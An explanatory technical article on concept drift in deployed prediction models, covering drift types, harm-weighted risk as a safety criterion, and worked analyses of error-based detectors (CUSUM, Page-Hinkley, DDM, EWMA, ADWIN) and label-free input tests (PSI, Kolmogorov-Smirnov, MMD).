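# Concept drift and why detecting it or adapting to it does not guarantee safety

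## What concept drift is and what it would mean for a system to stay safe

Concept drift is a change over time in the relationship between a prediction model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A bank's credit model learns from past borrowers which applicants tend to repay, and a spam filter learns from old mail which messages its users throw away. Both keep making predictions after borrowers and spammers change their behavior, so their accuracy can fall even though nothing in the software has broken. Machine learning researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s and have two remedies, detection and adaptation. A drift detector monitors a stream of data or errors and signals when the stream appears to have changed. Adaptation is any update meant to fit a deployed model to current data. Neither remedy guarantees safety, because safety depends on how much harm the model's errors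 do, and that harm can grow even while a detector works correctly and an update raises average accuracy.

### Inputs, outcomes and a distribution that moves

Every case that such a model handles has inputs x and an outcome y. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a chemical plant, where x is a set of sensor readings at a particular moment and y is the true quality of the product at that moment. Engineers train a model f on past cases for which they know both x and y. In use, the model receives only x and returns a prediction f(x). The true outcome, called the label, arrives later or, in some systems, never. The wait is a day for a forecast of tomorrow's food sales and may be a year for a forecast of bankruptcy.

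A joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Classical machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same in training and in use. Drift breaks the assumption, so the distribution needs a time index t, and it splits into two factors:

$$p_t(x,y) = p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)$$

Here p(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and p(y|x) gives the probability of each outcome given the input. Gama and colleagues define concept drift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes between two points in time.

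A change in p(y|x) is real drift, and a change in p(x) is input drift, which many papers call "virtual drift" or "covariate shift". Gama and colleagues give the example of a filter that selects relevant property news for a reader who is looking for somewhere to live. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. If a new editor changes the site's writing style, the filter receives unfamiliar wording, but dwelling houses still interest the reader, so this is input drift. If the reader instead buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, the same articles keep arriving in the same style, but their relevance reverses. This is real drift, and it can be detected only from what the reader does with the articles, not from the articles themselves.

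A housing crisis brings a different change. The site publishes more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, while the reader's interests stay put. The class frequencies p(y), meaning the shares of relevant and irrelevant articles, have moved. In this example the filter's rule remains correct, because the topic alone determines relevance. Where the inputs only hint at the outcome, a change in class frequencies produces real drift as well, as Bayes' theorem shows:

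$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 50% probability of having it. If the disease becomes rarer, until one patient in a hundred has it, this probability falls to about 8%, even though the symptom is still as common as before among both ill and healthy people.

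Authors define real and virtual drift differently. Gama and colleagues list several older meanings of "virtual drift", including one that covers changes that move the boundary between classes and another that covers only changes that leave the target unaffected. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define real drift as a change in p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class. They also reserve the word "drift" for changes that nobody could foresee, so they treat hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, instead count seasonal spending as recurring drift. When they use credit card fraud to illustrate both kinds of drift together, they classify customers' holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift. The opposite classification would be about as defensible,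 since either event can alter both p(x) and p(y|x), and outside textbook examples the two kinds of drift tend to occur together.

### How drift unfolds over time

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift occurs when a new distribution replaces the old one at once, for instance when a plant swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate for a while, for instance when a reader whose interest is moving from dwellings to holiday homes keeps going back to dwellings. Recurring drift brings back an earlier distribution, as fashions and seasons do. A single anomalous reading is an outlier and requires no adaptation, though it can look like the start of a change when it arrives.

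What counts as a good response depends on the pattern of drift. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, observe that researchers studying sudden, gradual and incremental drift try to keep the drop in accuracy small and the recovery fast, while those studying recurring drift try to find the best-matching old concept quickly. It is much less clear how often each pattern occurs in practice. According to Gama and colleagues, many methods assume sudden drift that never recurs, although real streams often mix several patterns. Lu and colleagues found no comprehensive analysis of real streams that records when drift occurs, how severe it is and which cases it affects, and Read and Žliobaitė also call the literature on this point very limited. A method's success on simulated sudden drift is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle a slow change in a hospital or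 a bank.

In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) point out that two samples from the same source over the same period can differ in whether they show drift, merely because they were taken at different frequencies. They therefore define drift as a property of the process that generates the data. A process has drift if there is a positive probability that the data distributions at two randomly chosen moments differ. This is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time, so a general test for drift checks whether the data carry any information about when they arose. The definition is very broad. A new typeface on a scanned form would count as drift if the inputs include the image, and so would a change in the disease that the form describes.

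### Loss and risk

To say whether a change matters, one needs a measure of how well the model does. A loss L is a number that expresses how bad one prediction was, given its label. In the simplest version a correct prediction costs 0 and a wrong one costs 1. The risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it meets at a given time:

$$R_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_t}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

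Read and Žliobaitė start from the expected loss for a given input x, which is the sum of L(f(x), y) p(y|x) over the possible outcomes y. Averaging this over p(x) gives the risk, which is the error rate when the loss is 0 or 1. A change in either factor of the joint distribution, p(x) or p(y|x), can therefore change the risk.

A trained model can make more errors after input drift and fewer after real drift. The literature usually says that input drift leaves the decision boundary alone and real drift makes the model obsolete. The first half is right for a model that already makes the best possible prediction for every input, but trained models do not. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of common cases and 20% of unusual ones. If unusual cases make up a tenth of the stream, its error rate is 3.8%. If their share grows to a half, the error rate rises to 11%, even though p(y|x) has not changed.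 Khan and Sadaoui describe a similar case, in which a weather model learned from autumn data and then receives winter data. Real drift can lower the risk when it makes outcomes more predictable. If a model predicts an outcome that has a 90% probability, it errs in 10% of those cases. If the probability rises to 95%, real drift has occurred and the error rate falls to 5%.

Read and Žliobaitė divide the expected loss into a part caused by the model's own imperfection and an irreducible part caused by randomness in the outcome. Drift can raise the irreducible part by making the inputs less informative about the outcome. Even the best model for the new conditions then has a higher risk than the old model had before the drift, and retraining cannot bring the risk below that level. Researchers who study adaptation give this possibility little attention and usually define success as getting close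 to the best accuracy achievable at the time. If that accuracy is not good enough for the purpose, a different remedy is needed, such as better inputs or handing the decision to a person.

### A working definition of safety

An error rate counts all errors alike. A definition of safety has to weigh them by the harm they do, so that a missed illness may count as much as dozens of needless follow-up tests. A workable definition for a deployed model is then the following: its harm-weighted risk stays below a stated limit, for a stated population and a stated period. In symbols, with h for the harm that results from a prediction, G for the population, T for the period and τ for the limit:

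$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[h(f(x),y)\mid G\right] < \tau \quad \text{for every } t \text{ in } T$$

Each symbol stands for a choice that somebody has to justify. The population matters because the average over all patients can lie below the limit while the average in one clinic lies far above it. The period matters for the same reason, since a good winter can offset a bad summer in a yearly average. Gama and colleagues warn that, in comparisons between algorithms, one that does very well on the first half of a stream and very badly on the second can have the same average accuracy as one that is mediocre throughout. Under the formula, the limit must hold at every moment in the period, not just on average. In practice, a "moment" has to be an interval long enough to contain some labels, because nobody observes the expectation directly and any claim that it lies below τ rests on an estimate.

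Drift detection checks whether the data have changed, but a system is safe under this definition only if its risk stays within a limit. A model whose risk exceeded the limit at release can run for years on stable data, and a detector that never signals during that time is working as designed. A large change in the data can also leave the risk within the limit. The term "harmful shift" refers only to a change in the data that raises the risk above that limit.

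Engineers in other fields have long defined safety by a tolerance. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, sets rules for committees that write technical standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide expressly rejects the popular idea that "safe" means protected from every hazard, and recommends that drafters avoid the word where it adds no information. An IEC vocabulary entry on energy-storage systems adds that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. The working definition above follows this pattern, with τ as the tolerable risk.

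It is narrower than the guide, though. ISO/IEC defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a statement of tolerable risk specifies what is acceptable for both. An expected value multiplies the two and adds up the products. One chance in ten thousand of a harm of size 1,000 then equals one chance in ten of a harm of size 1, though a society may well tolerate only one of these. An operator who cares about rare disasters therefore needs a limit on severe harms as well as one on the average. Guide 51 also starts from a list of hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, whereas a loss function covers only what follows from a prediction and its label. A model can therefore meet its limit while users apply it to decisions it was not intended for.

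Two other rules in Guide 51 apply to drift. The first calls for reviewing the tolerable level of risk, in particular when technology and knowledge make improvement affordable. A system can therefore become unsafe because this limit has tightened, even if the data and the model have not changed. The second requires care that a measure which reduces one risk does not create another intolerable one. An automatic update, for example, may lower the error rate for most users but raise it for a few, and under Guide 51 the person who installs it has to assess both effects.

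### From STAGGER to the current surveys

Lu and colleagues trace the idea of concept drift to Schlimmer and Granger, who pointed out in 1986 that an example that looks like noise at one time may carry information at another. Their program, STAGGER, learned from one example at a time. In 1996, Widmer and Kubat described FLORA, a family of programs that learned from a window of the most recent examples and forgot each example as it left the window. Later versions changed the size of the window, recognised concepts that came back, and coped with noisy data. Most of today's vocabulary existed by then, though different communities reinvented the same strategies under different names.

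Žliobaitė's 2010 survey, *Learning under Concept Drift*, focused on how to select training data when the data keep changing. Gama and colleagues, including Žliobaitė, then surveyed the whole field of adaptive supervised learning in a paper published in final form in 2014. Their main contribution is a four-module plan of an adaptive system, which remains a useful guide.

The system predicts the outcome for each new case, computes the loss when the label arrives, and may then update the model. The memory module determines which past data the learner uses and how it phases out old data, for example with a window or with weights that shrink with age. The learning module uses those data to build a new model or adjust the current one, and it may combine several models. The loss estimation module tracks how well the predictions match the labels. The change detection module compares recent data or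 losses with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they have changed, which can trigger an update. This module is optional, because a learner that continually trains on recent examples adapts without an alarm. The property-news filter would store the reader's latest clicks, count wrong suggestions, detect a jump in the count, and retrain on the articles from after the house purchase.

This plan has no counterpart to the limit τ. It uses the loss estimate to improve the model and detect change, and the loop keeps running whether or not the loss is tolerable. An operator could add a fifth component that stops the system when the estimated harm exceeds a limit, but the design does not require one.

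### What the surveys assume

Gama and colleagues are open about the limits of their work. They weight all misclassifications equally when they set up classification. For evaluation in medical diagnosis, they mention a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, which can treat missed illnesses and false positives differently, but their definition of drift includes no weights for harm. They concentrate on real drift that is invisible in the inputs and refer readers elsewhere for drift that can be detected from the incoming data. They also acknowledge that supervised adaptive methods rely on labels arriving immediately, while in practice labels may be late, unreliable, biased or expensive. In one of their own applications, predicting fuel flow in an industrial boiler, the true flow is never available, and engineers can only estimate it afterwards from historical data.

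Gama and colleagues judge a detector by how likely it is to detect a true change, how likely it is to give a false alarm (a signal when the monitored quantity has not changed), how long it takes to signal a change, and how accurately it locates the moment of change. A detector could score perfectly on all four, and its user still might not know whether the change did any harm. They also suggest measuring how detection errors affect the performance of the whole adaptive system, which is closer to what safety requires, as long as "performance" includes the harm.

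Later surveys loosen some of these assumptions. Lu and colleagues bring input drift back into scope and review detectors that compare distributions of data. They say research should report not just whether drift has occurred but also how severe it is and which region of the data it affects. They found little progress on labels, since most methods still assumed that the true label becomes available after each prediction. Their review also covers class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. This is related to the problem that some errors do more harm than others, but it is distinct because a rare outcome isn't necessarily a serious one.

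Read and Žliobaitė take the broadest view of loss, allowing any loss that suits the task. In one of their examples, the loss includes the harm of waiting. A doctor who delays a diagnosis until more test results are in will probably be more accurate, but the patient may deteriorate in the meantime. They separate the stream of cases that need a prediction from the stream of labelled pairs, which always runs at least one step behind. They also criticize researchers for overemphasizing accurate drift detection even when the task is classification. This criticism is reasonable for safety, since a user who can estimate the loss directly has less need to know whether the distribution changed. Where labels are missing, however, the user may only be able to monitor changes in the inputs.

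Hinder and colleagues address this situation in their survey, which deals with monitoring in places such as factories and critical infrastructure, and with detectors that work on the data alone, without labels. They object to using a model's loss as a general sign of drift, because the connection between loss, adaptation and real drift is "rather vague" and depends on the type of model and the set-up. The objection is sound if the aim is to find every change in a system. It also implies that drift is a poor guide to loss, so an operator who detects a change in unlabelled data still has to find out how it affected the predictions.

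Khan and Sadaoui review and test 15 methods for labelled streams that track a model's performance, and contrast them with detectors that compare distributions. Detectors that track the model's errors are directly linked to predictive performance, but they need labels, react to noise, and may miss changes that have not yet affected accuracy. Detectors that compare distributions need no labels and can catch such changes, but they require more data and raise more false alarms.

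## Detectors that watch a model's errors

Detectors that track a model's errors all use a sequence of 1s and 0s, written e₁, e₂ and so on. Each time a label arrives, the operator compares it with the prediction and records 1 for an error or 0 for a correct prediction. Because the detector uses only this sequence, it can run beside any classifier, such as a decision tree or a neural network. While nothing changes, the sequence behaves like tosses of a biased coin with an error probability p, and the detector is meant to signal when p rises.

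A rise in a model's error rate is hard to detect because the number of errors also varies by chance. A model with a steady error rate of 10% will usually make between 4 and 16 errors in 100 cases, so 15 errors in one batch is weak evidence that the rate has risen. Waiting for more cases makes a real rise easier to distinguish from chance, but if the rise is real, the model keeps making extra errors in the meantime. *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013) describes the field's aim as a compromise between detecting a change within the fewest observations and keeping the risk of false detection tolerable. Statisticians worked on this compromise for factory inspection long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Page published CUSUM in 1954, and Roberts published the EWMA chart in 1959.

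In all the worked examples below, the error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. The examples show average behavior, and on a real stream a detector will signal somewhat earlier or later.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the errors in excess of a reference rate. In the version that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, analyze, the total after case t is

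$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

Here p₀ is the error rate before any change, and δ is a tolerance, the rise in error rate that the operator is willing to ignore. The detector signals when the total exceeds a threshold λ, then resets the total to zero. It stores only one number, however long the stream runs.

With a reference rate of 0.10 and a tolerance of 0.01, each error adds 0.89 to the total and each correct prediction subtracts 0.11. At a 10% error rate the total loses 0.01 per case on average, and since it can't go below zero, it stays small. At 20% it gains 0.09 per case. For a jump of size Δ, the expected delay is therefore roughly

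$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta-\delta} = \frac{50}{0.10-0.01} \approx 556 \text{ labelled cases}$$

for a threshold of 50. By then the model has made about 111 errors, where the old rate would have produced 56. A rise of only two percentage points takes about 5,000 cases, and a rise smaller than the tolerance never builds up except by chance.

A detection delay measured in labelled cases can last months. A clinic that confirms 20 diagnoses a week would need 28 weeks to collect 556 labelled cases, plus any time spent waiting for the labels.

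A lower threshold shortens the delay in proportion but makes false alarms much more common, because the expected time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, as Minato and colleagues note. In the example, thresholds of 8, 25 and 50 give delays of about 89, 278 and 556 cases. By a standard approximation for random walks, the average gap between false alarms is roughly a thousand cases at a threshold of 8, a hundred thousand at 25 and tens of millions at 50. The acceptable threshold depends on the volume of cases. At a threshold of 25, a payment system with 100,000 labelled transactions a day would have a false alarm about once a day. The clinic would have one about every century, but would still wait 14 weeks to learn that its error rate had doubled.

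CUSUM also needs an accurate reference rate. An estimate from 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, nearly as large as the tolerance in the example. If the true rate is 12% and the operator has entered 10%, the total climbs by an average of 0.01 per case, and the detector signals after about 5,000 cases even though the error rate hasn't changed.

The Page-Hinkley test avoids this by replacing the fixed reference with the running mean of the stream. It adds up the deviations from that mean, less the tolerance, and signals when the sum has risen more than λ above its lowest point so far:

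$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \bar{x}_t - \delta), \qquad m_T - \min_{t\le T} m_t > \lambda$$

The test has to compare each value xₜ with the mean at the time xₜ arrived. In their survey, Gama and colleagues print the formula with the latest mean in every term, which would make the deviations cancel and the sum always equal −Tδ. The test needs to store only a few numbers and, like CUSUM, accepts values other than 0 and 1.

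The running mean causes a different problem because it moves toward the new error rate, which shrinks the difference the test is meant to detect. At the settings used above, the test takes about 780 cases to detect a jump from 10% to 20% that follows 1,000 cases at 10%, and about 570 if the jump follows 10,000. If the jump comes after only 200 cases, the mean rises so fast that the sum peaks at about 28 on average, and a test with a threshold of 50 would usually miss the change.

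Default settings don't carry over from one kind of data to another. CapyMOA's *Page-Hinkley Drift Detector*, a manual page for a data-stream software library, lists a default threshold of 50, a tolerance of 0.005 and a minimum of 30 cases. In its example, the values are 0 or 1 up to position 999 and between 4 and 7 afterwards. The detector signals at position 1,014, soon after the change, and again at 1,685, a false alarm because nothing changes there. The later values scatter nearly four times as widely as a stream of zeros and ones with a 10% error rate, so the same threshold is less strict for them than for a model's errors.

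### DDM and the cost of a long calm

In 2004, Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which treats learning like a production process on a control chart. After i cases, the detector computes the error rate pᵢ over all cases since its last reset, and the standard deviation of that rate:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

It records the values of pᵢ and sᵢ at the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then has two levels:

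$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{alarm: } p_i+s_i \ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts storing incoming cases. It trains a new model on these cases if the error rate then reaches the alarm level, but treats the warning as false if the rate falls back. The rule applies only after 30 cases because it relies on a normal approximation. The detector uses a constant amount of memory, plus extra space for the stored cases during a warning.

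Suppose the error rate has been steady at 10% for 1,000 cases. Then s_min is 0.0095 and the alarm level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095, or about 12.8%. If the error rate then jumps to 20%, the overall rate pᵢ rises slowly, because it averages the new cases with the thousand old ones. The warning comes after about 105 further cases and the alarm after about 240, when pᵢ (11.9%) plus sᵢ (0.9%) reaches the alarm level. The new model therefore has only the 135 or so cases between the warning and the alarm to learn from.

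After 10,000 steady cases, the detector takes about 640 cases to signal the same jump. The average now contains ten times as many old cases, so each new error moves it about a tenth as far. The alarm level has also come down to 10.9%, much closer to the normal rate, because s_min has shrunk to 0.003. But the distance to the alarm level shrinks only with the square root of the calm period, while the dilution grows in direct proportion to it. The delay therefore grows roughly with the square root, and reaches about 1,940 cases after a calm of 100,000. Warnings are slowest for a model that has worked well for years, when its users probably have the least reason to check it by hand.

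The experiments in the original paper did not expose this weakness. Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams that changed every 1,000 cases. In several of them the change reversed the classification, so an accurate model began getting nearly everything wrong. When the error rate jumps from 5% to 95% after 1,000 cases, DDM signals after about 15 more cases. On one such stream, detection and retraining cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. A perceptron, a simple linear classifier, gained much less, and on three of the eight streams it did slightly worse with detection. DDM never signalled in a further test on census data collected at a single point in time. This is some evidence that it avoids false alarms, but it comes from one dataset and one learning algorithm.

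DDM's two levels correspond to nominal confidence levels of 95% and 99%. These would apply to a single test, but DDM runs a new test after every case, and the minimum it records comes from the point in the stream where errors happened to be lowest. Neither percentage therefore gives a false-alarm rate for the whole stream. Minato and colleagues left DDM out of their comparison on simulated financial data because its default thresholds raised too many false alarms.

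EDDM, a variant of DDM, counts the cases between one error and the next. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it divides the average distance plus two standard deviations by the highest value that sum has reached. It warns when the ratio falls below 0.95 and signals drift below 0.90. They recommend EDDM for gradual changes and DDM for sudden ones, but note that EDDM is sensitive to noise.

### A weighted recent error rate

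An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent cases more weight, which avoids the dilution that slows DDM. Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, adapted this older chart to a classifier's errors. With a weight w between 0 and 1, the recent error rate is

$$Z_t = (1-w)Z_{t-1} + w\,e_t$$

They recommend a weight of 0.2. The last ten cases then make up 89% of the average. The detector compares Zₜ with p̂ₜ, the plain average of all errors so far, which serves as an estimate of the rate before the change. It signals when

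$$Z_t > \hat{p}_t + c_t\,\sigma_t, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)\,\frac{w}{2-w}\left(1-(1-w)^{2t}\right)}$$

The control limit cₜ sets how many standard deviations Zₜ may deviate from its expected value. The detector updates each average from its previous value, so it uses constant memory.

The main advance is in how the user chooses the limit. Ross and colleagues start from an acceptable average number of cases between false alarms, and use simulations to find the limit that achieves it for each error rate. Without knowing this average, the user can't tell whether the detector's signals are likely to be real. Ross and colleagues give the example of a detector that signals five times in a stream of 500 cases. All five signals may well be false if the detector gives a false alarm every 100 cases on average, but most are probably real if it gives one every 5,000.

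At an error rate of 10%, σₜ settles at 0.10. For one false alarm every 400 cases, the published formula gives a limit of about 3.36, so the detector signals when Zₜ passes 0.44. If Zₜ starts at 0.10, two errors in a row raise it to 0.42 and a third raises it to 0.54, so three consecutive errors can trigger an alarm. The detector therefore catches large jumps quickly, but a system with 4,000 labelled cases a day would have about ten false alarms in that time. Its short memory also makes it poor at detecting small rises, since ten cases look much the same at a 10% error rate as at 12%.

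The published settings need checking before use. At an error rate of 10%, the formula for one false alarm per 1,000 cases gives a limit of 1.91, lower than the 2.15 for one per 100. A lower limit can't make false alarms rarer, so at least one of these formulas must be wrong at that rate. The pseudo-code also uses p̂(1−p̂) where the derivation requires its square root. Anyone who implements the method should recompute the limits by simulation.

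### ADWIN

CUSUM and EWMA require the user to decide in advance how large a change matters or how quickly to discount old data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a detector designed to avoid this guess. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values that grows while the data look stable and shrinks after a change. The input can be any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, including an error stream.

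At each check, ADWIN cuts the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁, and compares their averages. It tries many positions for the cut. If the averages differ by more than ε at any of them, it signals a change and drops the older part. With n for the length of the whole window and α for a confidence parameter (called delta in most software), the bound is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0+1/n_1}$$

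ADWIN's threshold for detecting drift comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent, bounded values differs from its expected value by more than a given amount. The inequality assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, so ADWIN needs no estimate of the normal error rate.

Published definitions of m differ by a factor of two. The definition above comes from Bifet and Gavaldà, while the survey by Gama and colleagues has 2 in the numerator, which gives the ordinary harmonic mean. Hoeffding's inequality shows that Bifet and Gavaldà's definition is right. If the true mean has not changed, the probability that two sub-window averages differ by at least ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²), with m as in that definition. For two sub-windows of 1,000 cases and α = 0.002, the original formula limits the chance of a false signal at that cut to one in two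 million. Doubling m raises the limit to one in a thousand. The window has up to 2,000 possible cuts, and the limits added over that many cuts exceed 1, so they give no guarantee about the overall chance of a false signal.

With the original definition, two sub-windows of 1,000 cases give m = 500, and the smallest difference that they can certify is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}\ln\frac{8000}{0.002}} \approx 0.123$$

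An error rate of 10% would have to rise above 22.3% before ADWIN signalled on this comparison, so it would miss a doubling. This calculation uses the default α from the *ADWINConfig* manual page of Frouros, another drift-detection library. With the survey's suggested value of 0.2, the detectable difference falls to 10.3 points. The bound is cautious because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable stream possible. A stream with 10% errors varies far less, so ADWIN could detect smaller changes with a bound that used the stream's actual variance.

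To save memory, ADWIN stores sums over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more cases instead of every value in its window. Frouros keeps up to five blocks of each size by default, so a window of 10,000 cases takes about 55 sums. Memory use grows with the logarithm of the window length. To save computing time, the default setting also checks for change only once every 32 cases, which can delay detection by up to 31 more cases.

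The length of the calm period affects the detectors very differently. The table shows how many cases each needs, on average, to signal the jump from 10% to 20%. CUSUM and Page-Hinkley use a threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01, DDM uses its standard levels, and ADWIN uses α = 0.002 and checks after every case.

| Detector | After 1,000 calm cases | After 10,000 calm cases |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, correct reference rate | 556 | 556 |
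| Page-Hinkley | 780 | 570 |
| DDM | 240 | 640 |
| ADWIN, Hoeffding bound | 4,200 | 920 |

A long stable period before the change slows DDM but helps ADWIN, because it gives ADWIN a more precise older average to compare with. These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, since their false-alarm rates at these settings are very different. Smaller changes take more cases to detect. For a jump of five percentage points instead of ten, CUSUM needs about 1,250 cases, and ADWIN needs about 5,200 if 10,000 stable cases came before the jump. After only 1,000 stable cases, ADWIN can't detect the smaller jump however many new cases arrive, because its bound stays too wide.

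### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from any of these detectors is evidence only that the mean of the chosen error stream has moved away from the detector's reference level. That level is a fixed error rate for CUSUM, the lowest error rate so far for DDM, a running average for Page-Hinkley and EWMA, and the mean of the older part of the window for ADWIN. The strength of this evidence depends on the false-alarm rate, which benchmark tests can help establish.

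The alarm does not identify the cause. The error rate can rise because p(y|x) has changed, because more difficult cases are arriving or because a sensor has failed. It can also rise because a new employee records outcomes differently, in which case the model may be as good as before and the labels wrong. Retraining would help if p(y|x) has changed, but could do damage if the labels are wrong.

The end of an alarm does not show that the problem is over. DDM resets its error statistics after each alarm, and ADWIN drops the older part of its window. If the retrained model still errs in 20% of cases, that rate becomes the new reference level and the detector stops signalling. A model that adapts by itself can also recover before a cumulative detector has accumulated enough errors to signal.

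The overall error rate also hides changes that affect only a few people. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the cases and its error rate rises from 10% to 50%, while everyone else's stays at 10%. The overall rate rises to 12%. CUSUM with a threshold of 50 and a tolerance of 0.01 needs about 5,000 labelled cases to detect this rise. About 250 of them come from the group, and the model gets about 125 of those wrong. If the group makes up only 2% of the cases, the overall rate rises by 0.8 points, which is below the tolerance of 1 point, so the CUSUM total never builds up.

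Improvement elsewhere can completely hide the small group's rising error rate. If the error rate for the other 95% falls from 10% to 7.9% while the small group's rises to 50%, the overall rate stays at 10%. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that drift can leave the error rate unchanged, but they expect this to be very rare and think detecting it is less important because classification performance does not suffer. That is reasonable if all errors are equally bad and only the total matters. It is not reasonable for the small group in this example, or for a medical model that starts to miss more illnesses but raises fewer false alarms.

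An operator who knows which groups matter can run a separate detector for each. With the same settings, a CUSUM on the small group's own errors would signal after about 128 of its cases, or some 2,600 cases overall, about half the delay of a single detector covering all groups. This requires a record of who belongs to which group and enough labels from each, and every additional detector adds false alarms.

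*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) proposes an EWMA chart for models that predict a number. The chart tracks the average of only the largest residuals, the gaps between predicted and true values, and can raise an alarm only when that average rises. A cluster of bad predictions in one region of the data affects this average much more than it would affect the overall mean, and the operator doesn't have to specify the region in advance. If the average includes too many residuals, ordinary cases dilute the cluster, but if it includes very few, a small number of wrong labels can cause an alarm.

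## Detectors that see no labels

A detector that counts errors can't work until labels arrive, and the labels for some of the most consequential predictions take the longest. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud, because a dispute or investigation has to finish first, and at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, because the loan has to mature. Reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. A payment system that handles 100,000 transactions a day with a 30-day label delay makes 3 million decisions before the first label arrives.

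Other labels are available quickly but cost too much. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) calculates that checking a hate-speech filter on Twitter by labelling 0.5% of 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people for 12 hours each. Many systems fall between having all labels and having none, and *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) describes these cases by the share of labels that arrive and how late they come. When the share is close to zero or the delay is very long, a detector can use only the inputs and whatever the model computes from them.

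### Comparing old inputs with new

Most unlabelled detectors compare a reference sample, often the training data, with a recent one. Banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. The operator divides a feature such as income into B bands, and finds the share of cases in each band, pᵢ in the reference sample and qᵢ in the recent one:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}(q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

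Suppose 30% of a lender's past applicants had low incomes, 40% had middle incomes and 30% had high incomes. If the recent shares are 20%, 40% and 40%, the index is 0.07. If they are 10%, 40% and 50%, it is 0.32. A common industry rule treats anything above 0.2 as drift, but it doesn't account for sample size. With ten bands and 100 cases in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 by chance when nothing has changed.

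The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bands. For two samples A and B, let F(x) be the share of a sample with values at or below x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, and the test signals when that gap is too large for samples of m and n cases. In the form that Yu, Wang and Príncipe (2018), in *Request-and-Reverify*, use, the rule is

$$D=\sup_x\left|F_A(x)-F_B(x)\right| > s(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{m+n}{mn}}$$

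where s(α) depends on the chosen false-alarm rate and is about 1.95 for a rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the limit is a gap of 8.7 percentage points. The first income change above opens a gap of at least 10 points, so this test would signal even though the PSI of 0.07 looks harmless.

With 100,000 cases in each sample, the limit falls to 0.9 points, and the test flags changes far too small to matter. Solozobov cites a 2022 study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered operationally. Repeating the test daily for many features adds more false alarms.

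Tests on one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose two yes/no features always agree, with half the cases "yes" on both and half "no" on both. If they start to disagree in every case, with each feature "yes" in half the cases, neither feature's own distribution has changed, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for each is zero. Yu and colleagues' defense of single-feature tests therefore relies on an assumption about the data, that the joint distribution is unlikely to change if none of the separate feature distributions does.

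Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features together. It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for similar cases and close to 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ drawn from the old data and z and z′ from the new,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)]$$

The formula compares the similarity within each sample with the similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the example with two features, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an average similarity of 0.684 within each sample and 0.607 between them, so the squared discrepancy is about 0.15 and a large enough sample would reveal the change. The user has to choose the kernel's width, and a poor choice makes all pairs of cases look about equally similar.

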